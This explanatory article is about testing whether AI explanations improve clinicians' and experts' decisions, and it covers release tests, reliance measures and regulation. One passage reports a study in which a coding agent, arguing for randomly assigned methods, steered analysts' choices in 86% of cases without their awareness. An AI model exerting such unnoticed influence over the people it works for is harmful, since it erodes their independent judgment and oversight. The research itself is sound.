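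| Version | Share of cases used | Accuracy when used | Accuracy in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 68% | 78% | 75.4% |
| Explanation B | 68% | 83% | 78.8% |
| Explanation B | 30% | 83% | 73.9% |

If the explanation takes so long to read that she opens the tool for only 30% of patients, she makes fewer correct decisions than with the bare recommendation. Explanation B loses its whole advantage once its use drops below about 42%, even though it works as well as it did in the laboratory. If use of both versions falls to 30%, the explanation's five-point advantage shrinks to 1.5 points, and a trial would need about 11 times as many cases to detect it.

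SHAKED's evaluation did not compare versions with and without explanations, so nobody knows whether its explanations affected use. Equal lengths of stay don't show whether doctors made better decisions. The formula could be too pessimistic if doctors open the tool mainly for patients it can help with. It would be too optimistic if they skip the tool late in a shift, when they are tired and most likely to make mistakes.

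Other pilots show how much use varies. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* reports that 18 of 28 senior physicians used a new records assistant daily for a month, while five stopped using it after first exploring it. That tool retrieved documents and did not recommend diagnoses. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* lists distrust, disrupted work and alert fatigue among the reasons intensive-care and emergency staff do not adopt decision-support systems. Del Gaizo et al. (2026), who studied brain-bleed software in remote radiology, emphasise false alarms and delays as well as whether doctors can interpret the output.

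A hospital can measure u from the software's records, without asking anyone. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) studied uptake in Kenyan clinics this way, using records of every consultation over eight months.

### Judgment calls with no correct answer

All of these clinical tasks have an answer that someone can eventually check, but much professional work does not. For example, two statisticians can measure a farm's productivity in different ways and both defend their choice. In such cases there is no wrong advice to reject, so team accuracy, over-reliance and break-even accuracy have no meaning.

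Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, found a way to measure an AI's influence on these decisions. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of a policy or treatment. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic that writes and runs code. The practitioners used it to analyse data on a fictional farming cooperative's advisory programme and recommended whether to expand or end the programme.

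The analysis required four decisions about method, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists some of them, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, never falsify data and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

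Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the decisions about method, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent's coin flips had no influence. Reversing the agent's preference therefore changed the probability of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points (86 minus 14). This is what we would see if the agent determined 72% of the decisions and participants followed their own views in the other 28%, with those views matching the agent's preference half the time by chance.

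The agent's arguments about the final recommendation had a smaller and statistically uncertain effect of 17 points (p = 0.069). But the choice of method affects the result of an analysis, and so which recommendation the result seems to support. In an exploratory analysis, knowing only which methods the agent was randomly assigned to favor was enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An expert who carefully reviews only the agent's conclusion may therefore miss most of the agent's influence.

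Participants' own accounts did not reveal this influence, so interviews or questionnaires would have missed the effect that random assignment detected. When participants explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Following the agent may have been reasonable, since both options were defensible and accepting a reasonable suggestion saves time, especially in a one-hour exercise about an invented cooperative. The harm would come from many analysts following agents with the same preference. Suppose 100 analysts working alone would split evenly between two methods. If they all used such an agent and followed it as often as these participants did, 86 would choose one method and 14 the other. Readers may then commit correlation neglect by treating that agreement as independent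 confirmation, although most of it came from a single source.

The trial can't show whether the agent's reasons persuaded people, because no group had an agent that stated a preference without arguing for it. Participants may have gone along because the agent was doing the work. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or simply complied. KIberblick notes that they registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but small changes to the plan couldn't explain an effect of 72 points.

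Some decisions have no single right answer but can still be given a partial score. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), researchers rated the quality of clinicians' treatment choices for simulated patients. To separate good advice from poor, they estimated the score someone would get by always following each AI. If experts can't agree on how to score the choices, a tester can measure how much the AI changes people's decisions but not whether it improves them.

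### Where expertise makes a difference

In studies that isolate the effect of an explanation, the overall result is about the same for professionals as for online participants. Explanations have raised trust or agreement more reliably than accuracy, and much of the benefit comes from the AI's answer. The two groups differ most clearly in the errors they already tend to make. Lay people in the mole experiment became much less accurate when the advice was wrong, while clinicians reading brain scans more often erred by rejecting correct advice. An explanation that makes people more willing to agree could therefore help the clinicians but be dangerous for lay people.

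Xu says in Zewe's article that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. If so, the protection depends on when the clinician sees the explanation as well as on her expertise. Physicians who read a written explanation before making their own diagnosis were classed as deferential 19 points more often than those who diagnosed first. That measure is crude, for the reasons above, but a tool that shows its advice immediately may deprive doctors of the chance to form their own view first.

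Expertise also helps only if experts can check what they are shown. A radiologist can compare a mark on a scan with the bleeding she would expect to see there. The causal-inference practitioners knew their subject, but they couldn't determine from the data which of two defensible methods was right, and they usually chose the agent's. The physicians who kept following uninformative drug labels had no knowledge to compare the labels with, because the disease was invented. An anaesthetist who reads Prescience's breakdown can check whether the volume of air per breath is low, but not whether it should multiply the risk by 1.4.

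## Run the test and decide on release

A hospital can't predict from trials run elsewhere how its own anaesthetists will use its tool, because the users, the tasks and the AI's errors all differ. It can find out by testing the tool with them on stored cases, before it affects any patient.

### What to compare

The test needs five scores on the same kind of cases:

- *Person alone*, to see whether AI help improves on current practice.
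- *AI alone*, which needs no participants, because the tester only has to mark the AI's answers.
- *Recommendation only*.
- *Recommendation with confidence*.
- *Recommendation with explanation*.

A tester should randomly assign participants to the four versions that involve people. The explanation's effect is the explanation version's score minus the recommendation-only version's score. The confidence version's score shows whether the hospital could get the same gain more cheaply by displaying confidence instead of an explanation. If the released tool would show both, the explanation version in the test should too.

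Leaving out the recommendation-only version can make the explanation seem to help when the gain came from the recommendation. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), people made predictions from census data with no AI, with an AI's prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. Those who saw explanations did significantly better than those without AI (p < 0.001). But people who saw only the prediction also did better than those without AI, and the two AI groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.28).

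The hospital can skip the test if the joint error table shows that the team's accuracy ceiling is barely above the AI's own accuracy, since no display could then help much.

### How much wrong advice to include

An AI that is right 80% of the time gives only eight wrong recommendations in 40 cases. A tester needs about 160 wrong recommendations per version to distinguish an error recovery of 30% from one of 45%, the difference between the plain recommendation and explanation B in the anaesthetist example, even if every decision is independent. Participants would have to judge 800 cases per version to see that many at the AI's natural error rate, or 320 if half the recommendations were wrong.

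The tester then has to reweight the results to the error rate expected in use, multiplying the score on right advice by 0.8 and the score on wrong advice by 0.2. The table shows this calculation for the anaesthetist.

| Version | Score on right advice | Score on wrong advice | Raw score, half the advice wrong | Reweighted to an 80% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 90% | 30% | 60% | 78% |
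| Explanation A | 95% | 15% | 55% | 79% |
| Explanation B | 92.5% | 45% | 69% | 83% |

The raw scores put explanation A five points below the plain recommendation, although it would do a point better in use.

Reweighting can't correct for a change in behaviour. People who notice that half the advice is wrong will trust it less than they would trust the real tool, especially if they see the outcomes. Adding fewer extra errors is safer. With the rates in the first row, the estimate of team accuracy is most precise when about 28% of the advice is wrong, so a test with 30% wrong advice loses almost no precision and still contains 50% more errors than the real AI would make.

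*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that used a similar share of wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists first read ten mammograms with only correct suggestions, to build their trust, and then read 40 more, 12 of which came with wrong suggestions. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so a test with only senior staff would have missed the larger drop in accuracy among inexperienced radiologists.

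In that study, the researchers made up the suggestions rather than taking them from a working AI. A hospital should draw wrong recommendations at random from its own model's recent errors, since invented ones may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. It should also count missed oxygen drops and false alarms separately, so that it can weight each by the harm it does.

#### The nursing study

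*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (*npj Digital Medicine*, June 2025) is a good model for this part of the test. Its authors include Mike Rayo and Dane Morey of Ohio State University (TDAI, *Data Science Spotlight*, 2025). The researchers describe the experiment in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

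In the study, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who went on to have an emergency and low concern for the others. Participants worked with four displays: no AI, a predicted chance of an emergency, annotations that marked the relevant vital signs, or both the prediction and the annotations. The AI's predictions ranged from very accurate in some cases to badly misleading in others.

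Participants were 53% to 67% better at telling emergencies from other patients than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A loss of 100% means they could no longer tell the two apart, and a larger loss means they worried more about the other patients than about the emergencies. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect.

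The AI did badly on some cases that unaided nurses found easy, and its misleading predictions led people to get those cases wrong. A joint error table would have made the team look promising, because the nurses and the AI made different errors and the team's potential accuracy was high, so only a test with people could reveal the problem.

These results are for the extremes, and they come almost entirely from students working on ten cases. A hospital can't use them to estimate harm until it knows how often its own AI misleads that badly. The researchers recommend reporting results separately for cases where the AI does well, struggles and fails. That is sound advice, but someone choosing between two displays also needs the total weighted by how often each kind of case occurs, because a display that does worse in the rare failures can still save more patients.

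### Whether to ask for a first judgment

In many experiments, the person answers alone, sees the AI's advice and answers again, following the three steps set out in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). Only this design gives all eight reliance patterns. Bo, Wan and Anderson used it in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025) with 400 online workers and GPT-4o advice that was wrong half the time. On two hard LSAT questions, participants scored 36.0% alone and 46.1% after the advice. Because they had recorded first answers, Bo and colleagues could also calculate that always picking the better of the two answers would have scored 62.1%.

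They chose the design partly because it forces people to think. Online workers who see the advice at once have little reason to work on the question, which can inflate over-reliance. The design makes sense for studying how people weigh advice, but a release test should measure how the tool will perform, and many tools show their advice immediately.

Two studies tested whether clinicians do better when they see an AI's output before or after making their own assessment. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI more often, even when it was wrong, if they saw its findings immediately than if they first had to give a provisional assessment. They still performed slightly better overall when they saw the findings immediately. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 physicians to use a customised GPT-4 either before or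 after making their own assessment. Scores averaged 85% for those who used the AI first and 82% for those who used it second. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.7 points in favour of judging first to 7.6 points in favour of using the AI first, so the order could matter a good deal or hardly at all.

Everett and colleagues also ran into a problem that could affect any test of a language model. The physicians who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that the answers had influenced its analysis. A tester should keep first judgments where the AI can't read them.

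The main test should present the steps in the same order as the released tool. If that tool shows its advice immediately, the tester can collect unaided judgments in a separate session. The tester can also ask a smaller random group to make a first judgment before seeing the advice, to measure reliance patterns. Comparing this group's final accuracy with everyone else's shows how much asking for a first judgment changed accuracy.

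### Match the test to real use

Participants should be the people who will use the tool, including trainees and night staff. They should have about as much time per case as they do at work, and the same interruptions if the tester can arrange them. They should learn case outcomes only as often as they will in practice, because outcome feedback changes how people use advice.

Payment also needs care because it can change how much participants rely on the AI. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a bonus scheme cut average reliance from 0.51 to 0.13. Some participants said they had solved tasks themselves just to get the bonus, even when they thought the AI was right. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to designing such payments, mentions paying people for accuracy on cases where the AI is wrong, to discourage blind reliance. This would distort a release test, because participants would look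 for errors much harder than they do on an ordinary shift. If a hospital considers a missed oxygen drop as bad as ten false alarms, it should tell participants so and score them that way.

Real users can also decline to decide. An anaesthetist who doubts a reading can check the sensor or call a colleague. Access to AI seems to make people less willing to hold off on an answer. In two studies in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI withheld an answer 36% and 44% of the time, while those who could consult an AI almost never did. A test that forces a yes or no would hide such a change, so testers should include the same alternatives to answering that the real job allows and decide in advance how to score them.

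#### Give participants enough information

Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a 60% chance of rain has made a sensible choice, even if it stays dry. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if a perfect reasoner could have found a better one from the information participants had. They examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. Researchers drew conclusions about people's shortcomings in 39 of them, but in only ten of those 39 did at least one version of the experiment give participants enough information to support such conclusions.

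Their main example is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights that may be late. Participants see the flight's details, the AI's prediction and a figure labelled as its confidence, and they lose 50 cents for each mistake. Nobody tells them how common delays are or exactly what the confidence figure measures. The group with explanations follows more wrong advice, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. But even a perfect reasoner could not work out the chance of a delay from the information on the screen. Participants have to guess, and their guesses probably differ.

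For a release decision, this objection casts more doubt on the explanation of why people made mistakes than on the count of correct decisions. If anaesthetists make more correct decisions with one display than with another under working conditions, the hospital should prefer that display, whether or not anyone reasoned badly. The count can mislead when participants know less than real users do. An online worker, unlike a working anaesthetist, has no idea how often a patient's oxygen falls during an operation.

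Hullman and colleagues recommend telling participants the possible outcomes, how common each one is and how the study scores each decision, or showing them a sample of past cases with results. A hospital should tell participants only what its users will know when they use the tool. If extra information helps in the test, the tool should include it.

### Why ratings and prediction tests are not enough

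Asking people whether they trust or understand an explanation is much easier than counting their errors. Another common shortcut is to test whether they can predict the AI's output from the explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared both shortcuts with real decisions.

Participants judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients in each of 24 photographed meals. A simulated AI was right on 75% of the meals. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers, and in the other, 102 people made the decisions themselves.

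| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred this version, when predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred this version, when deciding | 37% | 63% |
| Right decision when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right decision when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction test showed no difference between the explanations. The people making real decisions preferred the ingredient list and rated it as more trustworthy, but they were 15 points less accurate with it when the AI was wrong. A hospital that relied on the prediction test, or on people's preferences and trust ratings, could easily have chosen the ingredient list.

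Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people predicting the AI's answer have to study the explanation, while people making a decision can skip it. Thinking aloud may also lead people to study the explanation. When 11 people thought aloud as they decided, eight preferred the similar meals, as people did in the prediction task. Interviews should therefore come after the scored part of the test.

In this study, adding explanations to the recommendation also raised accuracy from 68% to 74%. Only 19 people saw the recommendation alone, and the statistical test (p = 0.02) seems to have treated each answer as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

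Ratings can also mislead in the other direction. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice. Ratings are still worth collecting, because doctors may not use a tool they dislike. Ratings may help predict how often people will use the tool, but not how well they will decide with it.

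### How many people to test

For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

SD is the standard deviation of participants' scores, and the difference is the smallest effect the tester wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size (80% power). With an SD of 6 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 141 people per group. Detecting a 1-point difference takes about 564 per group, because halving the difference quadruples the required sample.

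A standard deviation of 6 points is optimistic, because luck alone would produce about 6.3 points on 40 cases if everyone were equally skilled and right 80% of the time. In the 2020 study of census and reoffending data, scores had a standard deviation of 10.9 points. With that much spread, a test would need about 467 people per group to detect a 2-point change. A pilot with the hospital's own cases gives a better estimate than either figure.

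Few hospitals have hundreds of anaesthetists, but a smaller group can each use two versions on different cases, in random order, so that differences in skill cancel out. If 30 anaesthetists each judge 40 cases with the recommendation and 40 with the explanation, the test can detect a difference of about 4.6 points. To detect 2 points, each would need to judge about 210 cases with each version. These figures assume that the explanation affects everyone about equally. Another weakness is that someone who learns from the explanations where the AI fails will still know it when working without them. Comparing people who started with different versions helps reveal this.

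The formula also treats the cases as fixed. A test with many people but only three or six cases provides little evidence about performance on the next patient. Everett and colleagues accounted for the overlap between people and cases by simulating their trial with data from an earlier one. They planned for 225 completed cases, enough to detect a 10-point difference between the two orders, so they could conclude little from the 3-point difference they found.

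### Compare the team with an ideal decision-maker

You can't tell from a score of 78% whether the anaesthetist follows the AI too often or on the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these two problems using an imaginary decision-maker who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's. She knows how often each is right in cases of that kind and picks the answer more likely to be correct. She doesn't know which answer is correct in a given case, so she usually scores below the ceiling from the joint error table.

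In the running example, the anaesthetist and the AI disagree on 32 of 100 cases. The AI is right in 21 of them and she is right in 11. Suppose these disagreements fall into two recognisable groups. In the 20 with a clear sensor reading, the AI is right 18 times. In the 12 with a noisy reading, the anaesthetist is right nine times. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in the first group and the anaesthetist in the second, and gets 27 disagreements right. Adding the 59 cases that both got right brings the ideal decision-maker's score to 86%.

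Guo and colleagues then ask what the ideal decision-maker would score if she had to accept the AI's answer exactly as often as the real person does. The drop from 86% to that score is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The remaining drop to the team's actual score is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the AI on the wrong cases.

| Version | AI's answer accepted (of 32 disagreements) | Team accuracy | Ideal at the same acceptance rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
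|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 18 | 78% | 84.4% | 1.6 points | 6.4 points |
| Explanation A | 25 | 79% | 83.5% | 2.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Explanation B | 17 | 83% | 83.6% | 2.4 points | 0.6 points |

Explanation B hardly changes how often she accepts the AI's answer. Nearly all of its benefit comes from helping her choose better when to accept it. A designer who saw only the 6.4 points lost with the bare recommendation would know that a message urging more or less trust isn't worth adding.

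#### What the benchmark showed on the LSAT data

Guo and colleagues applied this to the LSAT task from the 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues. The human-AI teams in that experiment had outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but they achieved only a small part of the improvement open to an ideal decision-maker. Participants accepted the AI's answers somewhat too often, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which answers to accept, and none of the explanations significantly reduced either kind of loss.

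The original results seemed to support using explanations that make people less trusting, but the reanalysis suggests using explanations that help them recognise which answers to doubt. The size of the discrimination loss is less certain, because the main calculation assumes that the ideal decision-maker already knew the pattern of errors on each question, which is close to hindsight with only 20 questions. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious version of the calculation, which groups similar cases together, led to the same conclusions.

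The benchmark also assumes that an explanation contains only what an ideal reader could work out from the case and the AI's answer. This is true of highlighted words, but a passage retrieved from a document the person hasn't seen adds new information, which could lift a team above the benchmark.

### Choose what to release

Before seeing any results, the hospital should write down the smallest gain that would justify the explanation and the lowest error recovery it will accept.

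| Decision | Result that supports it |
|---|---|
| Release with the explanation | It beats both the plain recommendation and the confidence display by at least the chosen margin, and error recovery stays above the minimum |
| Release the recommendation alone | It beats the person alone, and neither confidence nor an explanation adds a worthwhile gain |
| Show confidence, or accuracy on similar past cases | It beats the plain recommendation, and the explanation does no better |
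| Automate | The AI alone beats every team, and the law and the hospital allow it to decide |
| Withhold | No version beats the person alone, or none reaches the minimum error recovery |

Many tests will end without a clear winner. If the explanation scores one point above the confidence display, with an interval from −1 to +3, the hospital can't conclude that they are equally good. It can test more people or release the simpler version, which is the better default because it takes less time to read and gives developers less to recheck after each update.

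#### Confidence and performance on similar cases

There is some direct evidence for showing users a confidence score. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), people were more accurate when they saw the AI's uncertainty than when they saw only its prediction, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049). But to be useful, the score has to be lower where the AI errs, and calibration does not ensure that. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) found no clear relation between a model's calibrated confidence and its accuracy on statements about confidentiality agreements. The model's accuracy did vary by type of statement, from 93% for those that agreed with the contract to 75% for those that contradicted it. In that case, accuracy by type would be more informative to a user than the confidence score.

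Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested a display of this kind in *Beyond Predictions*. Their 272 participants predicted whether people in California earned more than $80,000, with help from a model that was right 80% of the time. The researchers trained a decision tree on the model's mistakes. The tree sorted similar cases into groups, and the display showed the model's accuracy for each case's group, such as 82.5%. Participants did ten practice cases and 40 scored ones, and learned after each whether they had been right.

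| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

People shown either a confidence score or the AI's accuracy on similar cases did significantly better than people without AI, although the researchers recruited the no-AI group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding accuracy on similar cases gained 2.5 points (95% interval roughly −1 to 6), and adding a confidence score gained 3.5 points, with an interval that only just excludes zero. The study gives no reason to prefer accuracy on similar cases to a confidence score.

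*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), a later article by some of the same researchers, recommends that designers of clinical tools show information about similar cases, and describes it as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. In the original analysis, however, this information made people more likely to follow the AI in those cases than seeing only the prediction did. Four of the AI's eight errors came with reassuring figures, and a confidence score also made people more likely to accept them. People accepted these errors slightly less often with similar-case information than with a confidence score, but the difference was not significant.

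A written description of where the AI fails may also help. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people who saw only an AI's answers did worse at telling two kinds of woodpecker apart than people without AI. Adding a description of the AI's weakness brought accuracy on the woodpeckers back up, but it did not significantly raise overall accuracy because the woodpeckers were only part of the task. A hospital that already knows where its AI fails could try such a warning before building anything more elaborate.

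#### When the AI does better alone

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed Lai and Tan's fake-review experiment and found that even an ideal decision-maker gained very little from the participants' own answers. No explanation could have improved accuracy much on that task, and a website would be right to automate it. The trial by Everett and colleagues is less clear. The AI alone averaged 87% or 90% (the paper reports both figures), against 82% and 85% for physicians who used it, but the differences were not significant. That would not be enough to justify removing the physicians, who also do much that a written case leaves out.

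Withholding the tool is sometimes the right choice, even if its developers want to release it. A version that leaves staff unable to recover when the AI is badly wrong, as in the nursing study, should fail the minimum for error recovery no matter how much it raises average accuracy.

### What to log, and when to test again

For every case, the software should store the AI's version, advice and confidence, the display, and whether the user opened it. It should also store the user's decision, how long it took and, once known, the outcome. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends also recording each time a pathologist overrides the AI, so that others can audit the disagreements.

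Acceptance rates are the easiest figures to monitor, but they don't measure accuracy. In the running example, the anaesthetist accepts 86% of the AI's advice with the plain recommendation, 93% with explanation A and 85% with explanation B. Her acceptance rate is almost the same with explanation B as with the plain recommendation, although explanation B makes her five points more accurate. A sudden change in acceptance is a reason to investigate, but only a count of right and wrong decisions can show whether the change is good or bad.

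Outcomes can also be misleading, because an anaesthetist who acts on an alarm may prevent the drop that would have proved it right. To address this, experts can review a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's advice. The hospital can also keep showing the recommendation without the explanation in a small random share of cases. This provides an ongoing comparison between the two versions that other changes on the ward can't distort.

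The hospital should test again with users when:

- the developer updates the model or changes its instructions, especially if new errors fall on cases that staff have learned to trust;
- new kinds of patients or new equipment arrive;
- the AI's measured accuracy drifts towards the explanation's break-even accuracy;
- use of the tool, or the rate at which staff override it, changes sharply.

After a small update, a full test with people can wait if the answers and explanations barely change on stored cases.

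### What the EU and NIST ask

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. These duties do not yet apply. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, but left the duty of human oversight unchanged. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The European Parliament also expects the act to take full effect in 2028, according to its timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says they mainly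 bought time.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework recommends that organisations define how people will oversee an AI system, measure its performance under conditions similar to real use, and keep monitoring it after release.

The nursing researchers object in AI Frontiers that both documents call for human oversight without examining how an AI changes the overseer's judgment. A hospital could train its staff about over-reliance, give them a button to override the AI, and keep records of both, but still not know how many of the AI's errors the staff catch.
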